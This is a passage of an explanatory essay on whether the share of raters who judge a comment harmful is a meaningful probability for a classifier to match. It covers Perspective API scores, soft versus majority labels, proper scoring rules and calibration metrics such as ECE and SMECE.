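# Is the share of raters who agree a meaningful probability for a model to match?

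## What it means to ask a model to match the share of raters

Websites, researchers and AI companies often need to know whether a piece of text is harmful, and they usually find out by asking people, called raters or annotators. Raters often disagree. Suppose ten of them read the same comment on a news site and seven call it harmful. A computer model trained on many such judgements then reads the comment and outputs 0.7. This matches the share of raters who called the comment harmful, and by one common standard the model could not have done better, but it is less clear what the 0.7 is a probability of.

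A model of this kind is a classifier, which sorts items into categories, here "harmful" and "not harmful". Most classifiers return a number between 0 and 1 rather than just a category, and developers usually call that number a probability. For each comment in a training set, an algorithm compares the model's output with a target and adjusts the model to reduce the difference.

Someone has to choose the target, which can be a majority label or a soft label. The majority label is the answer that most raters gave. For the comment that seven of ten raters called harmful, it is "harmful", which the developer writes as 1. A comment that all ten raters called harmful also gets a 1. A soft label records the share of raters who gave each answer, so the split comment gets 0.7 for "harmful" and 0.3 for "not harmful". Training on soft labels encourages a model to treat the split comment differently from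 the unanimous one.

A model's output can be called a probability if the model is calibrated, meaning that among the cases to which it gives probability p, the predicted event happens in a fraction p of them. *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that assigns 0.2 to each of fifty tweets. About ten of the fifty should turn out to be toxic, and if twenty-five do, 0.2 is far too low. Calibration is a weak requirement, since the model does not have to identify which ten are toxic. Where 8 comments in 100 are toxic, a model that outputs 0.08 for every comment is calibrated but does not help a moderator tell which comments are toxic.

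Calibration also needs an event that either happens or doesn't in each case, so that someone can count how often it happens. For a weather forecast, the event is rain. When raters disagree about whether a comment is harmful, the event might be that one more person calls it harmful, or that it is harmful. A model can be well calibrated for one of these events and poorly calibrated for the other.

### The Perspective API and the Civil Comments data

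The most widely used product of this kind is the Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. A website sends in a comment through the API, an interface that lets one program call on another, and gets back a score for "toxicity". Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make somebody leave the conversation. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that the *New York Times* and other large publishers built it into their comment systems.

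Google and Jigsaw told users to read Perspective API's score as a probability. The service's home page, *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*, explained it as the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic, and Google's technical reference made "probability scores" the default output type. The developer documentation went further and described the score as a share of people. In a passage that a user copied on GitHub, it said the comment "You are an idiot" might receive 0.8, "indicating that 8 out of 10 people would perceive that comment as toxic".

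The training targets were also shares of raters, so the model learned to match the same quantity that Google described to users. According to the website of the moderation tool ModsysML, which reproduces Google's notes for developers, between three and ten crowdsourced raters tagged each comment, and the developers turned the tags into a ratio. A comment that 6 of 10 raters tagged as toxic, for example, got the label 0.6.

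The same notes confuse disagreement among readers with uncertainty in the model, which is an easy mistake to make. They suggest that a site with few moderators hold back comments scored 0.9 or higher, because 9 out of 10 people would consider such a comment toxic. They then say that a large publisher might spend extra time on comments between 0.3 and 0.7, "about which the model is uncertain". But a model might have excellent grounds for expecting exactly half of all readers to object to a comment, and its score of 0.5 would then express no doubt about readers.

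Much of the public data behind this work comes from Civil Comments, a commenting plugin that about fifty English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017. When the plugin shut down, its operators left the comments in an open archive, and Jigsaw had crowd workers label them. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes a set of 1.8 million comments for which each rater chose one of four answers: "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". According to TensorFlow's documentation, the toxicity label in the published data is the fraction of annotators, from 0 to 1, who assigned that attribute to the comment. To reduce the four answers to yes or no, someone had to decide how to count "Hard to Say". The raters also judged each comment without seeing the one it replied to.

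When Jigsaw released the individual judgements, VentureBeat reported that most comments went to between three and ten raters, from a pool of almost 9,000, although a few went to thousands. With three raters, the share who call a comment toxic can only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1, so it can't be 0.7. VentureBeat's account of the purpose matches the running example: if seven in ten raters call a comment toxic, a model trained on the data might put the chance that any one person will find it toxic at 70%.

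Other users of the data replaced the proportions with two-valued labels. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) converts the proportions for 448,000 of the comments into majority views, because its statistical method uses a two-valued variable in that analysis. Borkan and colleagues also needed a two-valued label. Their measures of bias compare a model's scores on toxic comments with its scores on non-toxic ones, and they report that 8% of the comments are toxic, a figure that makes sense only if every comment has been classified as toxic or non-toxic.

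### What became of the scores

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day, cites lower demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced, and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. To see what would be lost when it closes, Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 18 critiqued the tool, 83 tested it as one classifier among others, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter training text for language models, and 61 used it to grade or probe such models. The last three groups used its scores as measurements, so any mistake about what the scores measured passed into their findings.

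They judge that the score does not correspond to the prevalence of toxicity, its severity, or the agreement of annotators, though a user might take it for any of these. Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a public log of changes. When other researchers ran RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts for testing language models, through a later version of the service, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. Readers' opinions of the same sentences are unlikely to have changed that much in the meantime, so if the scores were estimates of how many people would object, the estimates from at least one version were poor.

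Part of the problem arose after training, when, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. No real comment section has that proportion. Where half of all comments are toxic, a calibrated score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3 that a comment is toxic. In a forum where 8 comments in 100 are toxic, as in Civil Comments, those odds shrink by a factor of 92/8, or 11.5, if toxic and harmless comments otherwise look the same as before. The score should then be about 0.17 instead of 0.7.

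Vidgen and colleagues had measured a gap of about this size in 2020. They collected tweets sent to candidates in Britain's 2017 general election and drew 1,000 of them, spread evenly over the range of Perspective's scores. Five trained annotators judged every tweet by Jigsaw's definition, and the majority vote determined its label. Tweets that Perspective scored at about 0.7 had only about a 0.2 probability of being labeled toxic. The 0.2 may be close to 0.17 by chance, since political tweets differ from news comments.

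This was also not quite a test of what Google had told users, because a majority label does not show what share of people object. But if 7 in 10 people object to a comment, a majority of five annotators should usually object too, and for these tweets that happened about one time in five. The result also depends on who the annotators are. These were university-educated and between 18 and 30 years old, yet they differed widely. The strictest found 103 toxic tweets in the sample and the most lenient found 12.

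Perspective's score failed to match the share of raters, at least on this material, but that doesn't discredit the share as a target. Hartmann and colleagues list ten requirements for Perspective's successor, and one is that its score reflect how much people agree, not how confident the model is. The question of what such a score would mean will therefore remain after Perspective is gone.

### Three readings of 0.7

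When a model outputs 0.7 for the comment that 7 of 10 raters call harmful, the output can be read as a next-rater probability, the chance that a rater drawn at random from a stated population would call the comment harmful. Google reads it this way in its documentation, with "people" as the population. The output is then a forecast of how people would judge the comment, not a judgement of the comment itself, and the ten raters are a sample of those people. Their observed share, 7 out of 10, estimates the population share, the fraction who would call the comment harmful if everyone in the population were asked. "People" is too vague a population because groups differ in what they flag, as Kumar, Kelley and colleagues found in a survey of 17,280 participants for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*.

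A moderator with a rule to enforce may instead want the probability, given the evidence, that the comment is harmful, whether or not raters think so. Raters' votes are part of that evidence, but seven votes out of ten don't necessarily make harm 70% likely. The probability depends on how reliable the raters are and whether they have all made the same mistake. It also makes sense only if there is a fact about whether the comment is harmful, which is easier to believe of a dangerous instruction than of a rude joke.

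The 0.7 can also be mistaken for a degree of harmfulness, and the phrase "toxicity score" encourages this reading. The user who quoted Google's documentation on GitHub was asking the makers of another toxicity classifier whether their scores were probabilities in the same sense or stood for "the extent of the toxicity". They answered that the scores were probabilities. Vidgen and colleagues warn that a score twice as high does not mean abuse twice as strong.

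Jigsaw itself measured degree differently. For the competition *Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*, it showed expert raters two comments at a time and asked which was more toxic. Entrants had to build a model that ranked about fourteen thousand comments in agreement with those choices. A count of yes votes does not measure degree, because all ten raters may agree that a comment is slightly rude. Still, share and degree can be related. Jigsaw says that each person may have their own bar for toxicity, and if raters decide this way, a more toxic comment clears more people's bars and gets more votes.

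The three readings give similar numbers on many comments, which may be why they are easily confused, but they differ for a comment that advises readers to mix bleach with vinegar to clean a bathroom. Suppose seven of ten raters know that this is dangerous and call the comment harmful, while the other three see a friendly household tip. If the ten are typical of the rater pool, the next-rater probability is about 0.7. But the mixture gives off chlorine gas, which injures the lungs, and anyone who knows this will put the probability that the advice is harmful close to 1. The three raters who disagree probably don't know the chemistry, so their votes are no reason to doubt the danger. The degree of harm could range from a cough to death, depending on the amount of gas, the size of the room and how quickly the reader leaves, and the share of votes doesn't measure it.

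A model that outputs 0.7 for this comment has matched the share of raters exactly. A site that wants to know how its readers will react could use that number as it stands, but the number would mislead a site that wants to keep dangerous advice off its pages or has to decide which of two harmful comments to deal with first. The training target is seven divided by ten for all of these uses, so the developer could have trained the model without considering any of them. Is that fraction a meaningful probability for a model to match, and if so, what is it the probability of?

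## The share as the chance that the next rater says yes

The chance that the next rater says yes is the easiest reading of 0.7 to defend, because it requires no assumption about harm. It requires a stated population, a random draw, and a yes-or-no answer from the person drawn. Suppose the population is the news site's 100,000 registered readers, and 70,000 of them would call the comment harmful if asked. If the site picks one reader at random, the probability of a yes is 0.7. The population share is then a probability in the same sense as the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn where 70 of 100 balls are red.

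The share can be read as the chance that the next rater says yes even if raters are wrong or disagree about what "harmful" means. A rater who misunderstands the comment and clicks yes still counts as a yes.

The premises require more than they seem to. A reader might say yes on Monday and no on Friday. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which treats human labels as measurements that contain error, allows that the same annotator may perform differently as circumstances change. The lottery then has to draw from all pairs of reader and occasion, and the share becomes a share of those pairs. Someone also has to choose the population, and the share can change a good deal with that choice.

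Researchers often abbreviate this argument. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, assume that the people who labeled a text are representative of annotators in general. They treat each answer as a Bernoulli draw, a random yes or no with a fixed probability of yes, and set that probability to the observed share. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) also treats vote shares as Bernoulli probabilities. But representative raters make the observed share only a reasonable estimate of that probability. Ten readers picked at random from the 100,000 will often split 6 to 4 or 8 to 2, while the chance that the next reader says yes is still 0.7.

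### When a proportion is a probability

Philosophers disagree about what probabilities are, and the next-rater argument differs slightly depending on the view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes finite frequentism, the view that the probability of an attribute in a group is the fraction of the group that has it. John Venn, who developed the view in the nineteenth century, wrote of male and female births that "probability is nothing but that proportion". If he was right, the share of the rater population that says yes is a probability, and no further argument is needed to show it.

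Treating the observed share as the probability has odd consequences. A coin tossed only once would have a probability of heads of 0 or 1, and every coin tossed an odd number of times would be biased. Rating data has the same problem. In *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a dataset for detecting sarcasm in an African language, three raters judged each text, so no observed share can be one half. It would be strange to conclude that no text in the dataset could divide the population evenly.

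The encyclopedia's author also doubts that every proportion should be called a probability. He puts himself in a group with the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle and Mount Everest. Half of the group is under seven feet tall, but it would be odd to say that he has a one-half probability of being under seven feet. If someone picks one of the four at random, however, the chance of picking something under seven feet is one half. Similarly, if ten people rate a comment because they happened to be online, their split is only a tally of those ten people unless there is reason to treat them as a random draw from a larger group.

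On the other main view, a probability is a degree of belief. A person who is 70% confident of a yes regards 70 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if the rater says yes. By a rule that the encyclopedia calls the Principle of Direct Probability, someone who knows that the relative frequency is 0.7, and nothing else relevant to the case, should be 70% confident. So the share is the right degree of belief about an anonymous rater, but it can be a poor one about a particular person. If a moderator learns that the next rater has flagged every comment so far, the moderator should be more than 70% confident of a yes, even though the population share hasn't changed.

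### Why training on single answers leads to the share

A developer can train a model to output the share without showing it any shares. Suppose the training set has one answer per comment, each from a rater chosen at random. Every target is then 1 or 0, but because of how training penalizes errors, the best output for a comment with a population share of 0.7 is still 0.7.

*Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) describes scoring rules through a game. A forecaster states probabilities, then learns the outcome and receives a penalty that depends on both. The scoring rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if any other statement gives a higher expected penalty. According to *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), the most popular strictly proper rules are squared error, also called the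 Brier score, and the logarithmic score, or log loss. Developers train classifiers with both.

Let p be the population share and q the model's output. Under squared error the penalty is (1 − q)² if the rater says yes and q² if the rater says no. Weighting each by its probability gives the expected penalty:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, so the penalty is lowest when q equals p. For a share of 0.7, the last term is 0.21, and no model can remove it without knowing which rater will answer.

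Under log loss the penalty is −ln q for a yes and −ln(1 − q) for a no, and its expected value is:

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this expression with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the lowest point is again at q = p. With a share of 0.7, an output of 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.61, and a more confident output of 0.9 gives 0.76.

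Training on a soft label, the share of raters who said yes, has the same optimum as training on one random rater's answer per comment. If 70% of raters said yes and the model predicts yes with probability q, the log loss on the soft label is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is also the expected log loss on one random answer. Under squared error, the two losses differ by p(1 − p), where p is the share who said yes. This difference doesn't depend on q, so the same prediction minimizes both.

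The choice of penalty matters here. If a developer instead used the plain distance between the model's output q and the answer, the expected penalty for a share of 0.7 would be 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q, which keeps falling until q reaches 1. Training on single answers would then teach the model the majority's answer, although training on a soft label with the same penalty would still teach it 0.7.

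Learning from raters' answers also matters. Ni and colleagues compared language models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with one checkable answer against related models trained on human feedback. On texts that raters disagreed on, the models trained on checkable answers came closer to the observed shares in only 18% of the comparisons.

### The same target in practice

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove the equivalence for log loss with any number of answer categories, then test how much it matters in practice. They used CIFAR-10H, which has 10,000 small photographs of objects in ten categories and about 50 human judgements of each photograph. They trained some networks on the soft labels. They trained others on one answer per photograph, drawn at random from its recorded answers at the start of each epoch (a pass through the training data).

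With all the recorded judgements available, average log loss against the raters' distributions on photographs held back from training was 0.505 for single answers and 0.510 for soft labels, a difference that chance could easily explain. Majority labels did much worse, at 0.728. As a check, the researchers also shuffled the distributions so that each photograph was paired with another photograph's answers. Accuracy fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten categories.

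Gheibi and Ghazizadeh then simulated four smaller budgets by sampling between 5 and 50 votes for each photograph. This time, all three ways of delivering single answers beat soft labels at every budget. With five votes, the log loss was 0.560 for single answers and 0.586 for soft labels. None of the twelve differences is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but none could have been with only five training runs per setting. Both methods train the network toward the share among the sampled votes, so any advantage must come from the path the network takes during training. Networks trained on single answers did settle in flatter regions, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss less. It is unclear why flatness should help when votes are few, and the experiment covers only one dataset and one kind of network.

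A side experiment is more relevant to anyone who plans to save money by hiring one rater per item. Drawing a new answer at every epoch gave a loss of 0.503, while keeping each drawn answer for 5, 10 or 50 epochs raised the loss to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669. In a dataset with one answer per item, the answer stays the same throughout training, and a large network can memorize it. The derivation above concerns an average over many draws. To learn that average from single answers, a model needs either fresh draws or many similar items, and 8,000 training photographs were apparently not enough.

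### What a single number can hide

So far the derivation has treated the population share p as fixed, but a model is usually uncertain about it. Suppose the meaning of a comment depends on a slang word that was rare in the model's training data. Given the model's evidence, there is a two-thirds chance that the word is a slur and 95% of readers would object, and a one-third chance that it is a harmless joke and 20% would. The expected penalty is linear in p, so averaging over the possible shares replaces p with its expected value, which is ⅔ × 0.95 + ⅓ × 0.20 = 0.7. The model should therefore output 0.7, even though neither possible share is close to 0.7.

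This 0.7 is as good a forecast of one rater's answer as the evidence allows. But the model would also output 0.7 for a familiar comment that 70% of readers are known to object to, and a site might want to treat the two comments differently. A large majority will certainly object to the familiar comment, while there is a one-in-three chance that four readers in five won't mind the one with the slang word.

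The same ambiguity arises with coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes two people who both give heads a probability of 0.5, one who has watched the coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses and one who knows nothing about it. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) point out that a predictor that predicts 50% is calibrated whether it has identified a coin as fair or can't distinguish between two coins with opposite biases.

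They also show that finding out which case a model is in generally requires two answers per item rather than one. For the familiar comment, two random readers both object with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. For the comment with the slang word, the probability is about 0.62, because one reader's objection is evidence that the word is a slur. An output of 0.7 alone does not contain this spread, and how a model should report it is a separate question.

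### How far ten raters can be from everyone

Developers also have to work with the observed share, which differs by chance from the population share, p. The standard error measures the typical size of this difference. For n raters, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, and since p is unknown, developers use the observed share in its place. The standard error is about 0.14 with 7 yes answers out of 10 and about 0.05 with 70 out of 100, so ten times as many raters reduce it only by a factor of about three.

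The textbook 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the observed share, which for 7 out of 10 gives 0.42 to 0.98. Intervals built this way should contain the true share 95% of the time, but Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) showed in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that the actual rate is often lower. When the true share is one half, the rate is 89% with ten observations and 85% with twelve. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend the Wilson interval or a close relative of it. The Wilson interval includes every population share that is compatible with the observed count, using a standard error calculated separately for each candidate share.

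If 7 out of 10 raters call the comment harmful, the Wilson interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.89, so the ratings don't establish that most of the population would agree. With 70 out of 100, the interval is about 0.60 to 0.78, which is enough to establish a majority. Both intervals assume that the raters were drawn at random, and neither accounts for error from asking the wrong people.

Small panels are most misleading when they agree. If three out of three raters say yes, the textbook interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.44 to 1. *Yor-Sarc* reports unanimous votes on 84% of its texts and takes the other 16% to show real uncertainty about sarcasm. But if 70% of people would call a text sarcastic, three random raters will all agree about it 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), and the text will then enter the training data as a clear case.

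Sampling error also limits how well any model can score. A perfect model would output 0.7 for every comment with a population share of 0.7. But ten randomly drawn raters give exactly seven yes answers only 27% of the time, so the model would miss the observed share on nearly three comments in four, typically by about 0.14. Another model could match those shares more closely only by fitting chance differences in which raters were drawn, and it would do worse with the next ten. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) guards against this by splitting each item's raters into two groups, one to determine the best score a model could reach and the other for scoring. Under this method, a classifier score clearly above that ceiling suggests a mistake, such as leaked test answers, rather than superhuman ability.

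### Whether the answers are the ground truth

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) make the boldest case for the share in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*. They argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct target for a model, "not a noisy estimate of it". They also call that distribution the ground truth.

Their experiment used three datasets:

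| Dataset | What raters judged | Items | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | Whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | 3,113 | 100 |
| POPQUORN | How polite a text is, in five grades | 3,700 | 6.7 on average |
| CIFAR-10H-Hard | Which of ten kinds of object a photograph shows, with ambiguous photographs over-represented | 1,103 | 50 |

For each dataset, they took a large pretrained model, left it unchanged, and trained a small network on top of it, once with soft labels and once with majority labels. They repeated the best version of each ten times from different random starting points.

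Their main measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra log loss from using the model's distribution in place of the raters' own. It is zero when the two match. Soft labels lowered it from 0.596 to 0.406 on the photographs, from 0.367 to 0.319 on ChaosNLI and from 0.430 to 0.361 on POPQUORN. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction of 32%, but these figures give reductions of 32%, 13% and 16%, which average about 20%. Accuracy at predicting the majority label rose from 52% to 55% on ChaosNLI and did not change significantly on the other two datasets.

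They also tested whether the models were uncertain about the same items as the raters, by correlating the entropy of the model's output with that of the raters' answers. Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one answer and grows as the probability spreads out. Soft labels raised the correlation from 0.13 to 0.28 on ChaosNLI and from 0.35 to 0.49 on the photographs. These are large relative gains, but the model's entropy still accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the raters' entropy on ChaosNLI and about 24% on the photographs.

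Sampling error can't explain much of the shortfall on ChaosNLI. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), which introduced the dataset, also reports answers from a second panel of 100 people for a few hundred of the items. The divergence between the two panels is about 0.04, according to *Distributed NLI* (2021). The soft-label model's divergence of 0.319 is about eight times that, so the model is failing to predict a distribution of answers that another hundred people would reproduce quite well.

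On POPQUORN, by contrast, chance in which raters were picked may account for most of the remaining divergence. Suppose that people's answers about a text divide 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10% over the five grades, and that a model outputs exactly those percentages. Its average divergence from the answers of seven random raters would still be about 0.33, if the divergence is computed with natural logarithms, as is usual. The soft-label model scored 0.361. A perfect model would score lower on texts with less disagreement, so there is probably some room for improvement, but much less than 0.361.

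The experiment shows that a model can learn the share, at least in part, but it is weaker evidence that the share is the right thing to learn. Minimizing log loss against a soft label is the same as minimizing the divergence from it, so Singh and colleagues evaluated both sets of networks on a divergence that only one set had been trained to reduce. The soft-label networks scored better, as the derivation predicts, and they would have done so even if all the raters had been misinformed.

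Sampling error is also a problem for the claim about ground truth. If the answers of one panel of 100 were the truth about an item, the slightly different answers of the second panel would be the truth as well. Singh and colleagues seem to accept this elsewhere, when they call the observed distribution a far better "estimate" than any single annotator's vote. It estimates the population's distribution, which could reasonably be called the ground truth, but only about how people in the population would answer.

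Whether the share of raters who agree is the ground truth about an item depends on the question. This is plausible for ChaosNLI, because *Distributed NLI* reports that the dataset's creators controlled quality strictly and that manual examination found most disagreements to be real differences of opinion rather than errors. It is harder to accept for the photographs. Singh and colleagues give the example of a blurry animal that one person might reasonably call a cat and another a dog, even though the animal was actually one or the other.

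Handwritten digits allow a rough check, because each writer had a particular digit in mind. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) recruited 480 people to judge images from MNIST, a standard collection whose labels come from the writing process. About six people judged each image. They were not unanimous on 40% of the images, and on about 3% their most popular answer differed from the original label. Pavlovic and colleagues largely treat these differences as corrections of mislabeled data, and some may be. But where the original label records what the writer meant, the new majority is wrong about the digit, even if it predicts the next person's answer well.

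Singh and colleagues limit their claim to legitimate disagreement, which would exclude raters who are mistaken. But a split of 7 to 3 looks the same whether the three have a different opinion or have missed a fact, so someone has to decide which it is on other grounds. Hiring more raters does not settle it. A thousand raters would measure the share for the bleach-and-vinegar tip more precisely than ten, but the mixture would be just as dangerous. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that where a true label exists, averaging more annotations does not in general remove the bias that annotation errors introduce into measurements of a model's calibration.

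## Calibrating to the majority label or to the share

A developer who has trained a model to output shares needs a way to check how well it does so. The usual check on a model's probabilities is expected calibration error (ECE), which compares the model's confidence with how often it is right. The developer takes the model's most probable answer for each item, sorts the items into bins by the probability of that answer, and computes:

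ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|

The sum runs over the bins, where N is the total number of items, n_b is the number in bin b, a_b is the fraction of those that the model gets right, and c_b is its average confidence in them. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with an average confidence of 0.9 and gets 80% right, then answers another 40 with an average confidence of 0.6 and gets 65% right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08. For yes-or-no questions, developers can also bin items by the model's probability of yes and compare the average probability in each bin with the fraction of items labeled yes.

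Measuring a model's calibration requires correct answers to compare its predictions with. Where raters disagree, researchers usually treat the majority label as correct, so a model whose probabilities exactly match the share of raters who chose each label gets a bad calibration score.

### The majority-label paradox

Suppose 70% of the population would call each of 100 comments harmful, and a model outputs 0.7 for all of them. If the whole population votes, the majority label is "harmful" every time. The model's prediction is also "harmful" every time, so it is right on all 100 comments with a confidence of 0.7. Its expected calibration error is 1 − 0.7, or 0.3, which makes it badly underconfident by this measure. To get a perfect score, it would have to output 1 for comments that 30% of the population finds harmless.

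Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, demonstrated the paradox on ChaosNLI, the dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence implies another. They compared RoBERTa, a language model, with an oracle, a hypothetical classifier that outputs the observed shares for every item. On about 1,500 items, the oracle had a calibration error of 0.25 and RoBERTa had 0.14. The oracle always agrees with the majority, so its error is one minus the average share of the majority answer, or the average share of raters who chose something else. After a standard recalibration, RoBERTa's error fell to 0.03, so it appeared about eight times better calibrated than the oracle, even though it picked the majority answer only 74% of the time.

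Hiring more raters makes the problem worse. If a site asks one person about each comment, that person's answer is the majority label, and 70% of the labels will be "harmful", which matches the model's output of 0.7. With three raters per comment, the majority label is "harmful" for 78% of comments. With five it is 84%, and with a hundred it is nearly 100%. The error of a perfect next-rater forecast therefore rises from 0 with one rater to 0.08 with three, 0.14 with five and 0.3 with a hundred.

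The majority label causes the paradox, which disappears if the developer scores the model against one randomly drawn answer per comment. About 70 of the 100 answers will then be "harmful", so the model is calibrated. A model that matches the share is also calibrated on any mix of comments, because among comments with a share of 0.4, for example, about 40% of the random answers will be "harmful". With only 100 comments, the count will typically miss 70 by four or five, but the error as a proportion of the comments shrinks as the developer adds more. Baan and colleagues argue only against treating the majority label as the correct answer, so the title of their paper goes further than their argument.

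A model's probability may stand for the chance that its answer is correct or for the share of people who would give that answer. If a site wants to know whether most of its readers would object to a comment, the model should give a probability near 1 when 70% of raters object. A model that outputs 0.7 is underconfident about that event, so the score of 0.3 can be correct.

### Leznik's case for a new metric

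Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, argues that expected calibration error is the wrong measure whenever the labels are probabilities, including shares of raters. The replacement, SMECE, keeps the bins but compares the model's average output in each bin with the average soft label in that bin. For the 100 comments, both averages are 0.7, so the error is zero.

Leznik supports this with a simulation in which each item has a known probability of yes, equal to 1/(1 + e^(−2x)) for some x between −3 and 3. One model outputs exactly this probability, and another exaggerates it, with outputs closer to 0 and 1. Leznik labels an item yes if its probability is at least one half. Against these labels, the exact model has an expected calibration error of about 0.115, whether there are 500 items or 10,000, and the exaggerating model does better, at 0.039. On SMECE, the exact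 model does better, at 0 compared with 0.077.

Leznik is right about labels made this way. But a label that is yes whenever the probability is at least one half is a majority label, so the simulation reproduces the paradox that Baan and colleagues described. More data can't reduce the 0.115, which is the average probability of the less likely answer, or the oracle's 0.25, which was the average share of raters outside the majority.

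Leznik makes the same complaint about outcomes drawn at random, but it is wrong in that case. Leznik claims that a gap remains however much data is collected, but elsewhere correctly concedes that the exact model's error against random outcomes approaches zero as the number of items grows.

Expected calibration error averages the outcomes in a bin before measuring their distance from the model's output. Over many items with a 0.51 probability of yes, 51% of the outcomes are yes, so the error is 0 for a model that outputs 0.51 and 0.48 for one that outputs 0.99. Leznik uses an item with this probability to conclude, mistakenly, that the measure favors the overconfident output. An output of 0.51 is about 0.5 away from the outcome whether the outcome is 0 or 1, and an output of 0.99 is slightly closer on average. Leznik's conclusion would follow if the measure added up these individual distances,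 which is the penalty that teaches a model the majority's answer.

SMECE is still useful to a developer who has the shares. With enough new raters for the items in a bin, the fraction of yes answers would settle at the average share, so SMECE estimates the same error as random answers do, with less noise. But it does not measure whether the labels are accurate. Leznik would also use it where the label is a radiologist's stated confidence that a scan shows cancer. If a radiologist says 70% for a set of scans of which only 40% turn out to be malignant, a model that copies the radiologist has a SMECE of zero but an expected calibration error of 0.3 against the biopsy results.

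### Calibrated on average, wrong on every item

Both measures average over bins, so a model can do well on them without matching the share for any comment. Suppose 50 comments have a share of 0.9, another 50 have a share of 0.5, and a model outputs 0.7 for all of them. The average share is 0.7, and if we draw one rater's answer at random for each comment, about 70 of the 100 will be yes. The model is therefore calibrated, even though it is off by 0.2 on every comment.

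Baan and colleagues therefore propose measuring, for each item, the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the raters' shares. This is half the sum of the absolute differences over all possible answers. With two answers, it equals the gap between the model's probability for one answer and the share of raters who chose it, which is 0.2 for each comment above. If raters split 60, 30 and 10% over three answers and a model outputs 70, 10 and 20%, the differences are 10, 20 and 10 points, so the distance is again 0.2.

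The oracle has a distance of zero by definition, and RoBERTa's average was 0.26. Temperature scaling, the recalibration that had cut RoBERTa's expected calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, reduced its average distance only to 0.22. The method divides the raw scores that a neural network computes for each answer by one constant, the temperature, before the network converts them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 spreads the probabilities out, and one below 1 sharpens them. After scaling, RoBERTa was badly wrong on fewer items, but it also matched fewer almost exactly. One constant for the whole dataset can make a model less confident in general, but it adds no information about which items divide people.

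Much of the remaining distance was avoidable, at least in principle. Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and used the shares in that sample as a prediction. RoBERTa's errors ranged much higher than those of these samples, both before and after recalibration.

The distance requires good estimates of the shares, as Baan and colleagues acknowledge. They also call it a proper scoring rule, which is correct if the shares are known but not if they are estimated from three raters per item. Suppose 80% of the population would call a comment harmful. Three random raters will all call it harmful 51% of the time, so a model that outputs 1 has a slightly lower expected distance (0.200) than one that outputs 0.8 (0.205).

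Squared distance avoids this, and two answers per item are enough to estimate it over a large dataset, although not for any particular item. Let q be the model's output, p the population share, and y₁ and y₂ the answers of two randomly chosen raters, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The product (q − y₁)(q − y₂) then has an expected value of (q − p)².

Another objection to expected calibration error, from Pavlovic and colleagues, is that it considers only the most probable answer. A model might give the majority answer its correct share of 60% and still divide the other 40% among the wrong alternatives. They instead use the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the raters' distribution, which covers all answers.

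### Recalibrating with majority labels

Developers also use labels to adjust a model's probabilities after training, so majority labels can distort the probabilities themselves as well as the calibration score. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured this distortion by computing expected calibration error twice, once against the majority label and once against answers drawn at random from the raters' distribution, averaged over 100 draws. They call a drawn answer the "true label". Although it is only one person's opinion, it is the right standard for a probability meant to predict the next rater's answer.

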